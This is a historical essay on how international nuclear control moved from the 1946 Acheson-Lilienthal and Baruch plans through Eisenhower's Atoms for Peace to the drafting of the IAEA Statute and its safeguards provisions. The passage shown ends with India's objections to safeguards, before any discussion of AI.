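# Atoms for Peace and the founding of the International Atomic Energy Agency: how a weak agency became an inspectorate, and what that suggests for AI

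## What was an atomic agency supposed to control, and what had failed before 1953?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental body based in Vienna. It opened in 1957 to help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and to check that they do not use that help to make weapons. Its inspectors now verify nuclear material in most of the world's countries, and people who want international control of advanced AI often point to it as a model. But in its first years the IAEA inspected almost nothing, and governments did not let it verify whole national programmes until the 1970s. A far stronger design had been proposed in 1946, and understanding its purpose and why it failed requires a little physics.

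### From uranium ore to fuel or bomb

Nuclear energy comes from fission, the splitting of a heavy atomic nucleus. When a neutron splits a nucleus, it releases energy and a few more neutrons, which can split further nuclei. Reactor operators hold this chain reaction steady and use the heat. In a bomb, the reaction grows uncontrollably in about a millionth of a second. Material that can sustain this explosive reaction is called fissile material, and it is chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Both have to be made from source material, meaning natural uranium and thorium, which is mined.

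*A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explained that uranium is the only natural substance able to maintain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. An agency could therefore control the production of atomic bombs by controlling the world's uranium.

About seven atoms in every thousand of natural uranium are uranium-235, the isotope (a form of an element with its own atomic weight) that fissions readily. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238. The two behave alike chemically, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their tiny difference in mass. Most power reactors today burn uranium with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons use about 90 per cent. Starting with a thousand atoms of natural uranium, a plant must remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238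 to reach 4 per cent, and only another 167 or so to reach 90 per cent. By the industry's standard measure of effort, and if the plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, making reactor fuel takes about two-thirds of the work needed to make bomb material from the same natural uranium.

A country can also skip enrichment, since some reactors run on natural uranium. Inside any uranium-fuelled reactor, whatever its purpose, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. The plutonium stays in the spent fuel, mixed with intensely radioactive waste, until a reprocessing plant dissolves the fuel and extracts it chemically. It can then be used in fresh reactor fuel or in the core of a bomb. Both routes to a bomb had worked by August 1945. David Fischer's *Eisenhower Proposes a New Agency* (1997), the opening of the IAEA's official history, recounts that the Hiroshima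 bomb used highly enriched uranium and the Nagasaki bomb used plutonium.

The same plants, and the engineers and chemists trained in them, can serve a power programme or a weapons programme. Barnard and colleagues called the two lines of development "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". For most of that course they differ only in what the owner intends, which no instrument can measure.

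This is why safeguards are needed. They are the records, reports, measurements and inspections by which outsiders check that nuclear material or plant is not put to forbidden uses. They mainly guard against diversion, which means taking material from declared peaceful use for weapons or for an unknown purpose. At a declared plant, the work resembles a bank audit. The operator has opened the books, and inspectors count and measure to see whether everything is still there, a process later called material accounting. Finding an undeclared plant is a different job, because there are no books to check. Inspectors need a reason to look in a particular place and the right to go there. A system can be very good at auditing declared plants while having almost no means of finding undeclared ones.

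### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 the General Assembly of the new United Nations set up a UN Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. To prepare the American position, the Secretary of State appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, which passed the work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired them, and the best known was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the Los Alamos laboratory during the war. Their study, published that March, is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

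Like most people, the consultants started with a plan in which nations would renounce the bomb but keep their atomic industries, and an international corps of inspectors would watch for cheating. After some seven weeks they unanimously rejected it. They still thought inspection vital as part of a larger system, but not an adequate safeguard if national programmes were otherwise free to make fissile material.

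Some of their reasons were practical. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individuals as well as on meters and accounts. Inspectors would also have to track the whereabouts of scientists, and probably of students. They would have to know the technology as well as the operators did, because they could not search intelligently for a factory whose working principle they had never heard of. Recruitment was also a concern, because Barnard and colleagues expected pure police work to attract the sort of man who had once joined the Prohibition squads.

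The deeper reason was rivalry. If a government may lawfully run a reactor that makes plutonium, its neighbours can rely only on its word and the inspectors' skill. Their suspicion gives them a motive to start their own secret programmes. On this view, better instruments would not make inspection work, because the problem was what governments were allowed to own.

So the consultants proposed to take the dangerous plants away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and would run the mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and plutonium extraction plants. It would also do all research on atomic explosives, so that no government could know more than it did. An activity counted as dangerous if it solved any of the main problems of making a weapon: getting the raw material, producing the plutonium or uranium-235, or building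 the bomb. Nations and companies could do the rest, mostly under licence. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine and science, and run small research reactors and power reactors that burned "denatured" fuel, which was fissile material mixed with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants estimated that about half of all atomic power would still have to come from the Authority's own plants.

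The plan's best idea is to make a national uranium mine a violation in itself. Under a simple ban on bombs, the mine would be legal and an inspector would have to work out what the ore was for. Declared plants would also be easier to audit, because the Authority would run them and could choose designs that were easy to check. To find hidden plants, it would rely on geological surveys and on the size of any effort running from mine to bomb, which the consultants thought impossible to conceal. If it suspected a site it had no right to enter, it might take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could ask the government concerned to allow access. The consultants offered this last proposal as something to explore, and it is the least developed part of the scheme.

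They planned for the possibility that a government would seize the Authority's plants on its soil. The plants were to stand in several countries, so that other governments could seize plants too and the first government would gain no lead over them. They estimated that a government would need a year or more after a seizure to build a militarily important number of bombs. Henry Sokolski quotes the passage in his lecture slides, *Early International Nuclear Controls* (2025).

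Denaturing came into doubt almost at once. On 9 April 1946 the State Department published the findings of a group of Manhattan Project scientists in a press release headed *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*. The scientists judged that building and using a plant to undo the denaturing would probably take one to three years, but that the delay might be only months if such a plant already existed. This weakened the case for leaving power reactors in national hands. It did not strengthen the case for relying on inspection alone, and if anything it meant that more of the industry had to be treated as dangerous. Fischer points out that the consultants' verdict on inspection conflicts with a basic premise of the later Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), under which governments keep their plants and inspectors visit them.

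### Baruch's changes and Moscow's refusal

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier who had advised earlier presidents, to present a plan. Baruch's speech to the UN commission on 14 June, printed as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept most of the consultants' design but asked for "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous plants, where they had wanted outright ownership. His major addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance by the treaty, for offences such as holding a bomb, separating bomb material or seizing one of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, any of the five permanent members of the Security Council could block such a penalty. Baruch insisted that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

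Baruch argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that long debate would use up the time left to stop it. This was reasonable, but no voting rule could have disarmed a great power that was set on cheating. The others would have had to coerce it, at the risk of war, whether or not it had a veto. Baruch was asking Moscow to give up the veto, its chief protection in the UN, in return for a power of enforcement that would have been hardest to use in the most important case, cheating by a great power.

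The order of events was just as hard to accept. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working. On 19 June Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse. A convention would first outlaw atomic weapons, every existing bomb would be destroyed within three months of the convention's entry into force, and talks on controls would come only afterwards. The Americans saw this as giving up their bombs for a promise. Under the American order, as the Soviets saw it, they would have to open their territory to foreign geologists and managers while the United States remained the only nuclear power.

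Gromyko set out the objections in a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He accused the Americans of seeking a monopoly and of putting off the ban indefinitely, and he defended the veto over sanctions as a foundation of the UN. He did not reject inspection as such, and allowed that a control body might take some of its everyday decisions by majority vote. But he did object to ownership by the authority. The following month, according to a press report kept by Papers Past, *Russia Wants Atomic Bombs All Destroyed*, he said the authority would interfere in the economic life of states. This was a serious complaint because the Soviet government planned its whole economy.

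Better terms probably would not have changed the answer. David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center, 2020) traces the Soviet side through cables from Stalin's files. Stalin had ordered a crash bomb programme in August 1945. In October 1946 a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within weeks the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding international inspection bodies to the Soviet programme, and Stalin agreed. Holloway takes this as an effort to deny the Americans a political victory, and doubts that either man thought agreement possible or even desirable. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. If that is right, both governments would have refused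 anyway, and the quarrel over the veto gave them a respectable reason.

### Deadlock, and the failure of secrecy

At the end of December 1946 the UN commission adopted a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The majority meant little because the report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed its own scheme, with regular reporting and inspection of national programmes. Fischer compares it to the system that the world accepted twenty years later under the NPT, except that it would also have covered the United States and the Soviet Union. The Americans and their allies rejected it as inadequate. The reasoning of the Acheson-Lilienthal report required them to, because the scheme relied on inspecting programmes that remained under national control.

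On 17 May 1948 the UN Atomic Energy Commission, in its *Third Report of the Atomic Energy Commission to the Security Council*, declared an impasse and said that it could not draft a treaty. In a telegram of 11 June, the State Department prepared the American delegation for a Soviet veto of a resolution on the commission's reports. If Moscow vetoed it, the delegation was to have another member move to send the reports to the General Assembly, and to argue that this was a procedural matter and could not be vetoed. Moscow vetoed the resolution on 22 June. That autumn the General Assembly recorded its "deep concern at the impasse" and asked the great powers and Canada to consult one another. In 1949, as the State Department's *Editorial Note* records, the commission's working committee voted that further discussion of the old proposals would serve no useful purpose.

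Washington had meanwhile tried a simpler policy of keeping the technology to itself. In July 1946, weeks after the Baruch Plan was proposed, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which forbade sharing information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed. The United States, Britain and Canada also set out to buy nearly all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, was among the officials who thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, but it took four. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952, and by then Norway and the Netherlands, which had taken no part in the wartime project, were running a joint reactor that could make plutonium.

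By 1953, Fischer writes, it also seemed too late to verify that neither superpower had hidden a stock of bombs or fissile material. Any new proposal would have to start without the worldwide control that the 1946 plans had required, and President Eisenhower deliberately started without it in the proposal he took to the UN that December.

The main dates, before and after that speech, are these:

- 1945: The United States tests the first atomic bomb in July and drops two on Japan in August.
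- 1949: The Soviet Union tests its first bomb on 29 August.
- 1953: Eisenhower proposes an international atomic energy agency on 8 December.
- 1957: The IAEA's founding treaty, the Statute, comes into force on 29 July.
- 1961: The Board of Governors, the IAEA's executive body, approves its first safeguards rules, INFCIRC/26. (INFCIRC stands for "information circular", the agency's numbered document series.)
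- 1963: The Soviet Union begins to support IAEA safeguards.
- 1968: The NPT opens for signature.
- 1971: The Board approves INFCIRC/153, the model for safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use in a state.
- 1977: The IAEA's safeguards agreement with the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), which has its own inspectors, comes into force.

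## What did Eisenhower propose in 1953, and what was it meant to achieve?

Eisenhower's *Atoms for Peace* (1953), his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December, opens with a long warning. The United States had set off 42 test explosions since 1945, and its atomic bombs were now more than twenty-five times as powerful as the first ones. Its stockpile had many times the explosive force of all the bombs and shells used in the Second World War. Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union also knew how to make atomic weapons, and Eisenhower expected other countries to learn in time, "possibly all others". Neither a larger arsenal nor air defences would protect a country, he warned, because an attacker with "the effective minimum number of atomic bombs" for a surprise attack could get enough of them through to do hideous damage.

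Eisenhower proposed that the governments "principally involved", which had to include the Soviet Union, start handing over natural uranium and fissile material from their stockpiles to an international atomic energy agency under the UN. The agency would store and guard this "bank" of material, and scientists would find ways to make it almost immune to seizure. Its more important duty would be to share the material out for peaceful work in farming, medicine and especially electricity, for "the power-starved areas of the world". He left the ratio of contributions to private talks and expected the first contributions to be small.

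Eisenhower promised to put before Congress any plan that would give researchers all the material they needed, begin to reduce the destructive power of the world's atomic stockpiles, show people everywhere that the great powers cared more about human needs than armaments, and open a new channel for talks. Only the second of these aims was disarmament, and he promised no more than a start on it.

Eisenhower presented the lack of worldwide inspection as a virtue, because governments could start without the "irritations and mutual suspicions" that such a system would bring. He was right about the mechanics. The Baruch Plan could not work until an authority controlled the whole industry, from the mines up, whereas a bank only has to weigh and analyse what a government delivers and lock it up. It does not need to know what the government has kept back, but this means that outsiders cannot tell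 whether a delivery is a tenth of a country's stock or a thousandth. Eisenhower did not mention safeguards on material leaving the bank. The State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, an internal account drafted in 1956, describes the need for them as "at least implicit" in the speech.

### How a bank might prevent a knock-out blow

The bank looks more like arms control once one knows what Eisenhower's advisers feared. In NuclearPolicy101's *Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace Program* (2021), the notes for one of his lectures, Sokolski traces the fear to NSC 68, a National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950. NSC 68 assumed that the Soviet Union would attack only when it could destroy the hundred largest American cities, and with them the industry that had won the last war. It expected about half of the Soviet bombs to reach their targets, so Moscow would need 200, which NSC 68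 expected it to have by mid-1954.

A State Department panel under Oppenheimer revised the estimate in January 1953. The Soviet Union might need as few as 600 bombs or as many as 15,000 to ruin the American economy beyond recovery, depending largely on how well American air defences worked. The panel estimated that an American knock-out attack on the Soviet Union would require a number of bombs "well into four figures". It concluded that an agreement would achieve a good deal without abolishing the bomb, if it cut stockpiles and bomber fleets until neither side needed to fear a sudden knock-out. Nobody could have drawn that conclusion in 1946. The panel added that any checking would have to be unintrusive, or Moscow would refuse again.

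In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a weapon about twenty times as powerful as its first. Eisenhower had the idea for the bank that same month. Equal contributions to it would have reduced the Soviet arsenal by a much larger share than the American one. Fischer's *Eisenhower Proposes a New Agency* puts the two arsenals in 1952 at about 1,200 American warheads and 50 Soviet ones. If each side had handed over the material for 40 bombs, the United States would have lost about 3 per cent of its stock and the Soviet Union 80 per cent. The Americans could have given three times as much as the Soviets and lost only a tenth. Eisenhower and his staff called the scheme "Baruch by the backdoor", because it would limit the Soviet arsenal without putting inspectors on Soviet soil.

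A country that makes *p* bombs' worth of material a year and gives away *c* adds *p* − *c* to its stockpile every year. A single gift only delays the day when the stockpile reaches the danger level. To stay below that level for good, the country must eventually give away everything it makes. Fischer's 1987 essay *Looking back* describes the agency's chief purpose as leaving neither power with enough material for a surprise knock-out. Equal contributions could not have achieved this, because the Soviet Union, the smaller producer, would have run out of material long before the American stockpile shrank noticeably. The United States would have had to give far more than it asked the Soviet Union to give.

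Eisenhower's own advisers saw other weaknesses. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American bomb and reactor programmes, suggested preventing theft by diluting the contributed material in so much liquid that a thief would need a supertanker full of it to make one bomb. But he warned that a hydrogen bomb needs only a fraction of the fissile material that a fission bomb needs for the same explosion, so the bank would not delay the danger by much once the Soviet Union had mastered true hydrogen bombs. In September, in *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities*, Strauss (1953) had also judged the idea worth studying but impractical for the time being, because the Americans knew too little about Soviet stocks and output.

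Three weeks after the speech, Robert Bowie, the State Department's chief planner, made what is probably the most damaging point in *Atomic Control Plan* (Bowie 1953). He noted that governments could set up the pool without stopping or inspecting production anywhere, and that it might hold only a very small part of what they had and made. A small pool was also easier to accept because governments with large stocks of their own would not have to depend on the agency's guards. A large transfer would raise much more serious questions about whether anyone could seize the store. The plan could therefore begin without inspection only because the pool was too small to disarm anybody.

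Sokolski objects, in his slides for NuclearPolicy101 (2025), that the planners ignored how few bombs it would take to knock out the American bomber bases. If he is right, a bank that kept the Soviet stock in the low hundreds would still have left the United States open to a crippling attack.

### What the governments pledged

The United States eventually pledged 5,000 kg of uranium-235, plus enough to match the other contributions. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg. By a measure the IAEA adopted later, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium is roughly enough for one bomb. The American pledge was therefore enough for about 200 bombs, the Soviet pledge for two, and the British pledge for less than one. Even these figures overstate the pledges' potential for weapons, because the Soviet material and most of the American material was to be low enriched, and so unusable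 in bombs without further enrichment.

Meanwhile, by Fischer's figures, the American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, and the Soviet one from 50 to 1,700. The United States added almost 2,200 warheads a year on average. Its pledge was equivalent to about five weeks of that growth, and the Soviet pledge to less than four days of Soviet growth. The Arms Control Association's *The Enduring Effects of Atoms for Peace* gives a larger American increase, from 1,005 warheads to more than 20,000 over Eisenhower's presidency.

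Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not make the two governments shrink their arsenals before they had decided to do so. Moscow would not have given up much highly enriched uranium while it was still scarce, and within a decade it was no longer scarce enough to hold back the arms race anyway. The peaceful half of the plan also had poor prospects. Eisenhower had told the Assembly that the capability for atomic power was "already proved", but by 1957 competitive nuclear power was still years away and there was a glut of nuclear material. Fischer remarks that even if the agency had built up stores of material, it would have had few customers for them.

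### Why Eisenhower made the offer

Although the disarmament plan was weak, Sokolski and Fischer both put arms control first among Eisenhower's aims. They have some good evidence, since his administration kept raising the threat of a knock-out blow long after the speech. In 1956, according to NuclearPolicy101, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told Congress that the main attraction of Atoms for Peace, together with a proposed halt to making fissile material, was that they would keep the Soviet Union from getting a stockpile big enough for "a completely devastating attack".

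The speech, however, grew out of a plan to be franker with the public about the arms race, not a plan for disarmament. Oppenheimer's panel had urged this frankness, and Eisenhower ordered a series of speeches under the code name Operation Candor, run by C. D. Jackson, his adviser on psychological warfare. Jackson and others found the drafts too grim, and Eisenhower never delivered them. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Chronology of the "Atoms for Peace" Project* (1954) dates the first discussions to April 1953, some four months before the President thought of the bank. He told the Assembly that he had first planned to say these things mainly to the American people. The wish to be candid accounts well for the first part of the speech, and the bank gave it the hopeful ending that the earlier drafts lacked.

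The speech also served to influence opinion abroad. The first purpose listed in the State Department history is helping to counteract the Soviet campaign to ban nuclear weapons, which had been winning support in other countries. In October 1953 Eisenhower had approved the "New Look", a cheaper defence strategy that relied on a "massive atomic capability" and treated nuclear weapons as available for use like any others. Because the government was relying more on nuclear weapons, it had good reason to be seen sharing nuclear material for peaceful uses. A draft *Special Report to the OCB on Information Planning on Nuclear Energy Projects* (January 1955) recommended scheduling news of peaceful uses around weapons announcements, to draw attention away from the weapons.

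The historian Marc Trachtenberg goes further in *Appendix Seven (Chapter Nine, Note 122)*, an online supplement to his history of the period. He argues that top officials did not think nuclear arms control was realistic but felt they had to go through with the "charade". He is writing about later proposals, the production halt and Open Skies (a plan for inspection from the air), so this is only indirect evidence about 1953.

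The last motive holds up best. Eisenhower believed that nuclear knowledge would spread whatever he did, and the Soviet Union would soon be able to offer nuclear help too. The Arms Control Association article stresses the fear in Washington that such offers would give Moscow a propaganda victory, especially in developing countries. The British writer Leonard Beaton complained in 1966 that only "a social psychologist" could explain why the owners of nuclear weapons should spread the industry that makes them. Fischer's answer is that the United States could slow the spread but not stop it. It could keep trying to preserve secrecy under the McMahon Act, or it could take the lead and attach controls, and no other government showed any interest in leading. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks secrecy would have lasted, but it does not explain why Eisenhower made the offer before anyone had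 worked out the controls.

These motives are compatible, and the offer was attractive because the United States stood to gain whether or not Moscow accepted. The Soviet Union would lose bomb material if it accepted and disappoint every country that hoped for cheap atomic power if it refused. The offer itself is therefore poor evidence of American sincerity. The diplomacy of the following year is better evidence, and the Americans gave up the disarmament claim almost as soon as it began.

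### Molotov's objection

The Soviet government replied on 21 December 1953 that the powers should first agree not to use nuclear weapons. The early talks were mostly about procedure. The Soviet side wanted meetings on the agency to alternate with meetings on a ban on using nuclear weapons. It also wanted Communist China included in the talks, which Dulles refused. On 19 March 1954 the Americans gave the Soviet side an outline of the agency. The Soviet foreign minister, Molotov, gave Dulles the reply in Geneva on 27 April. It survives in translation with the CIA's *Pravda Article on Atomic Pool Proposal* (1954).

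It contained two arguments against the bank. The first was that if governments gave up only a small part of their material, the rest would still go into bombs, and the contribution would only create the appearance of a reduction. Bowie had told his own colleagues much the same. The second, which was new to the exchange, was that power reactors also make bomb material, so spreading them would increase the world's supply with no limit or control on it.

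Molotov's physics was correct, and the American consultants of 1946 had built their whole plan around it. Strauss's tanker of liquid protected the uranium in the bank, but it did nothing about the plutonium that would form in a customer's reactor. Gerard Smith, the State Department's adviser on nuclear affairs, later wrote that he had to explain to a doubtful Dulles that Molotov "had been better informed technically than he". When the Soviets then asked how the Americans proposed to stop the spread, "the best we could reply was that 'ways could be found'".

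The official notes of 1 May and 9 July were hardly more definite. In them, the United States told Moscow that ways could be devised to guard against diversion from power reactors, and that some peaceful uses involved no weapon-grade material. The second claim was true of radioactive tracers in medicine, for example, but did not solve the problem of diversion from reactors. Bowie's office proposed a solution in which the agency itself would run the plants that enrich uranium and extract plutonium, so that developing countries would not need their own. But as NuclearPolicy101 points out, the agency did not yet exist, and only four countries knew how to do the work.

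Moscow had its own interests in objecting. CIA analysts read *Pravda*'s public rejection of the bank, on 29 May, as part of a campaign to make it politically hard for the United States to use nuclear weapons, and they thought the tone showed a fear of losing the propaganda contest. The objection could still be sound, and the Soviet government kept repeating it, by its own count for the third time in its note of 29 November.

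The Americans answered the charge that the bank would not reduce arsenals by saying that it was not meant to. In their notes of 1954, they described the agency as a way to begin cooperation on peaceful uses, which might improve the atmosphere for disarmament later. In September Dulles told the General Assembly that the plan's initial provisions would not affect Soviet military capability. He may only have been trying to reassure Moscow, but a bank that did not affect Soviet military capability could not keep the Soviet Union below the knock-out level.

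### From bank to clearing house

On 1 May the Americans had also told Moscow that they would go ahead without the Soviet Union if necessary. That removed the main reason for a bank, because if only the Western powers made deposits, only their stocks would shrink. The drafts reflect the change. The agency was to "furnish" nuclear materials from its own stores in the outline of 19 March, but to "arrange for" them in the *Preliminary Outline of an International Atomic Energy Agency* (1954), dated 8 September. On 5 November Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador to the UN, told the Assembly that the agency might do better to act as "a clearing-house for requests" than to take custody of fissile material.

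A clearing house puts a country that wants uranium in touch with one that has some, and the supplier ships it directly. This was cheaper and quicker to set up than a guarded store, but it meant the agency would have little of its own to offer and would depend on suppliers choosing to use it.

The idea of a bank partly revived in 1955. On 18 July the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered its 50 kg of fissile material, although its note still seemed to favour a clearing house. By October it had come to favour an agency that would hold material and control its use, and the Americans had also moved back towards the bank. In late August, experts from six countries had met in Geneva to discuss how to stop material being diverted from peaceful reactors. Molotov had raised that problem sixteen months earlier, but neither the Americans nor the Soviets were ready to put forward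 a concrete proposal.

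## Who wrote the agency's Statute, and what powers did it give?

On 22 August 1955, as the experts met in Geneva, the State Department sent 84 governments a draft of the agency's founding treaty, the Statute. Eight countries had negotiated it. The Americans had started with Britain and Canada, their closest partners in atomic work, then added France and the two chief uranium producers, Belgium and South Africa, according to the State Department's history of the talks. Australia and Portugal followed, so that the group would include every large uranium producer outside the Soviet bloc. The group had no member from Latin America or Asia. American officials knew this would cause trouble at the UN, but they thought eight was already rather many for drafting a treaty. Morehead Patterson, who led the American side, wanted a broad constitution that left the troublesome details for the agency to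 settle later, and the draft dealt with inspection only in general terms.

That autumn, delegates at the General Assembly complained that prospective members had too little say. The eight invited the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to help revise the draft, and promised a later conference on the final text. Meanwhile, officials from the US State and Defense Departments and the Atomic Energy Commission wrote a detailed safeguards article for the Statute, modelled on the inspection clauses in American supply agreements. It set out the minimum safeguards they would accept before the United States gave the agency any fissile material.

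The twelve countries met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. In *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting*, James Wadsworth (1956) told Dulles in confidence that the American revisions had "in large measure" been the basis of the talks. All twelve delegations voted for the text as a whole, although the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, India and Australia recorded reservations. On 20 September delegates from 82 countries met in New York to complete the Statute. They needed a two-thirds majority to change the draft, and had less than two weeks to propose amendments. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* describes the version they approved on 23 October as essentially the Washington draft.

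### Promotion and control

Article II gave the agency two jobs. It was to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to make sure, "so far as it is able", that nobody used its help to "further any military purpose".

The delegates never agreed on a definition of "military purpose." France proposed a definition that covered only the military use of nuclear explosions and radioactive poisons, which would have let a country run a submarine on agency fuel. In *Atoms for Peace: The New International Atomic Energy Agency*, Bernhard Bechhoefer and Eric Stein (1957), who had both worked for the American negotiators, thought it was better to have no definition than one that permitted atomic submarines. France withdrew its proposal, and the conference left the Board of Governors to decide case by case what counted as a military purpose.

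The two jobs also conflicted. The official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, which Fischer quotes, states that "international promotion and control of atomic energy were contradictory". The more the agency succeeded in spreading the nuclear industry, the more bomb material its inspectors would have to watch. This problem had just become apparent at the large scientific conference that the UN held in Geneva in August 1955. Some 1,500 delegates attended, and many governments came away wanting their own reactors. France used the conference to publish the technology of reprocessing spent fuel.

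While they prepared for the negotiations, American officials and scientists privately doubted that inspectors could make safeguards work. They discussed "spiking" nuclear material with substances that emit gamma rays to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. A task force estimated that one chemical plant of moderate size, presumably a reprocessing plant, would need 40 full-time inspectors. That was far fewer than the 300 that the consultants of 1946 had expected to need at an enrichment plant, but ten chemical plants would still have needed 400 inspectors, in addition to those needed for reactors. The officials were unsure whether the United States should join the agency, or support nuclear power stations abroad under its own agreements, if safeguards could not work.

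John Hall, who ran the commission's international division, asked whether the United States should therefore give up Atoms for Peace, and concluded that it should not. Withdrawal, he argued, would humiliate Eisenhower and would not prevent the spread of weapons, because other suppliers would take over the business and care less about diversion. Much the same reasoning had lain behind the 1953 offer. It is weaker for enriched uranium, since enrichment was the only technology besides the bomb itself that governments still kept secret. A country refused enriched uranium might have had to wait years for it, although the plutonium route would still have been open.

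### Who would run the agency

Article VI of the Statute gave most of the power in the IAEA to the Board, whereas in most UN agencies the conference of all members makes the final decisions. The Board wrote the safeguards rules, approved each safeguards agreement, appointed inspectors and judged whether a country had broken its promises. The General Conference, in which every member has a vote, could approve the Board's budget or send it back, but could not rewrite it. The Board decided most questions by simple majority, and no country had a veto.

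A seat on the Board was therefore worth having. The original eight countries considered giving votes in proportion to contributions, but experts said they could not put comparable values on such different materials. The countries also considered permanent seats for the leading atomic powers, and all eight asked for one. Their 1955 draft gave the Board sixteen members, with ten seats for suppliers of various kinds. India and the Soviet Union wanted geography to count for more, and the argument held up the Washington talks for about four weeks.

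India found the way out. Its formula divided the world into eight regions and gave seats to the most advanced country in each, so that technical standing and geography both counted. With two seats that the Americans and their allies insisted on adding, the Board came to 23 members:

- Five seats went to the members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", by which everyone understood the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
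- Five went to the most advanced member in each region that had none of those: Brazil, South Africa, India, Australia and Japan.
- Two went to other uranium producers, with Belgium taking turns with Portugal, and Czechoslovakia with Poland.
- One went to a supplier of technical assistance, probably a Scandinavian country.
- Ten went to members elected by the General Conference, with at least one from every region except North America.

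Wadsworth estimated that at least 13 of the 23 would side with the United States on every important question for the foreseeable future. India saw this too. It voted against the seat for a supplier of technical assistance, which it thought gave Western Europe too much, and abstained on the formula as a whole. Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria tried in New York to get more seats for Africa and the Middle East, but their amendment failed on a vote of 26 to 26, with 18 abstentions.

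The 1955 draft had reserved the suppliers' seats for countries that contributed to the agency. The twelve dropped this condition. Denmark and Iran proposed an amendment that would at least take contributions into account, but withdrew it after South Africa objected that nobody could measure them fairly. A leading atomic power could therefore help to run the agency for decades without giving it any uranium. Fischer points out that it did not even need a civilian programme, because the test was technology in general rather than its peaceful uses.

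### What inspectors could do

The safeguards in Article XII would have covered the whole life of a reactor. If a country asked the agency to help it build one, the agency would first examine the design and approve it only if the reactor served no military purpose, met the safety standards and allowed inspectors to do their work. Once the reactor was running, the operator would keep records of the fuel, the electrical output and any changes in the nuclear material, and would send in reports. Before the spent fuel was reprocessed, the agency would have to approve the method. It could also require the country to hand over plutonium for which it had no peaceful use.

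Inspectors would check all this on the spot, with access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone whose job involved the material or equipment under safeguards. Bechhoefer and Stein called these "truly unprecedented inspection powers", and noted that they were the same however little the agency had helped. But the agency had to consult the country concerned before choosing inspectors, and a Swiss amendment allowed the country's officials to accompany them as long as they did not get in the way. The Philippines wanted every team that investigated diversion to include one Soviet inspector and two from the other leading atomic powers. Sweden objected that this would bring national representation into an international staff, and the proposal got little support.

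The right of access itself caused surprisingly little argument. Countries that bought from the United States had already agreed to similar access for American inspectors, and Bechhoefer and Stein thought some of these countries might prefer international inspectors. But Bechhoefer and Stein also expected trouble when the agency first tried to use its powers.

"All places" meant only the places inspectors needed to visit to account for the material under safeguards and to check that the country was keeping its agreement. They could audit a plant that the agency had helped, but they could not search the rest of the country for plants nobody had told them about.

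If inspectors found a breach, they would report it to the Director General, the agency's chief executive, who would pass it to the Board. The Board would call on the country to correct it, and would report any confirmed breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board could also cut off the agency's help, demand its material back and recommend suspending the country's membership. Bechhoefer and Stein admitted that getting the material back would depend on the cooperation of the country that had misused it. Stronger measures would need the Security Council, where the veto that Baruch had tried to abolish still applied. The Soviet Union had proposed the clause that sent such questions to the Council.

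### India's case and the plutonium compromise

Arguments about safeguards took up about half of the New York debates, and India made most of them. Its delegate was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the country's atomic energy programme and had presided over the Geneva conference. In *When the IAEA was born* (2006), the French delegate, Bertrand Goldschmidt, recalled Bhabha's great prestige and set out his case at some length.

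Bhabha complained first of all that the rules were unfair. The nuclear powers would never need the agency's help, so they would never have its inspectors. They could also move uninspected material from their weapons programmes into their civilian plants and keep their industrial secrets. A country that had no uranium and could not buy any without conditions would have inspectors in the only nuclear industry it could build. India therefore wanted to exempt natural uranium from the safeguards, which several other developing countries likened to colonial rule.

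He also objected that the controls would never end. If the agency supplied fuel for a reactor, its safeguards would also apply to the plutonium formed in that fuel, then to any fuel made from the plutonium, and so on. India had nuclear materials of its own and wanted help mainly to get started, but accepting that help might mean having inspectors for ever.

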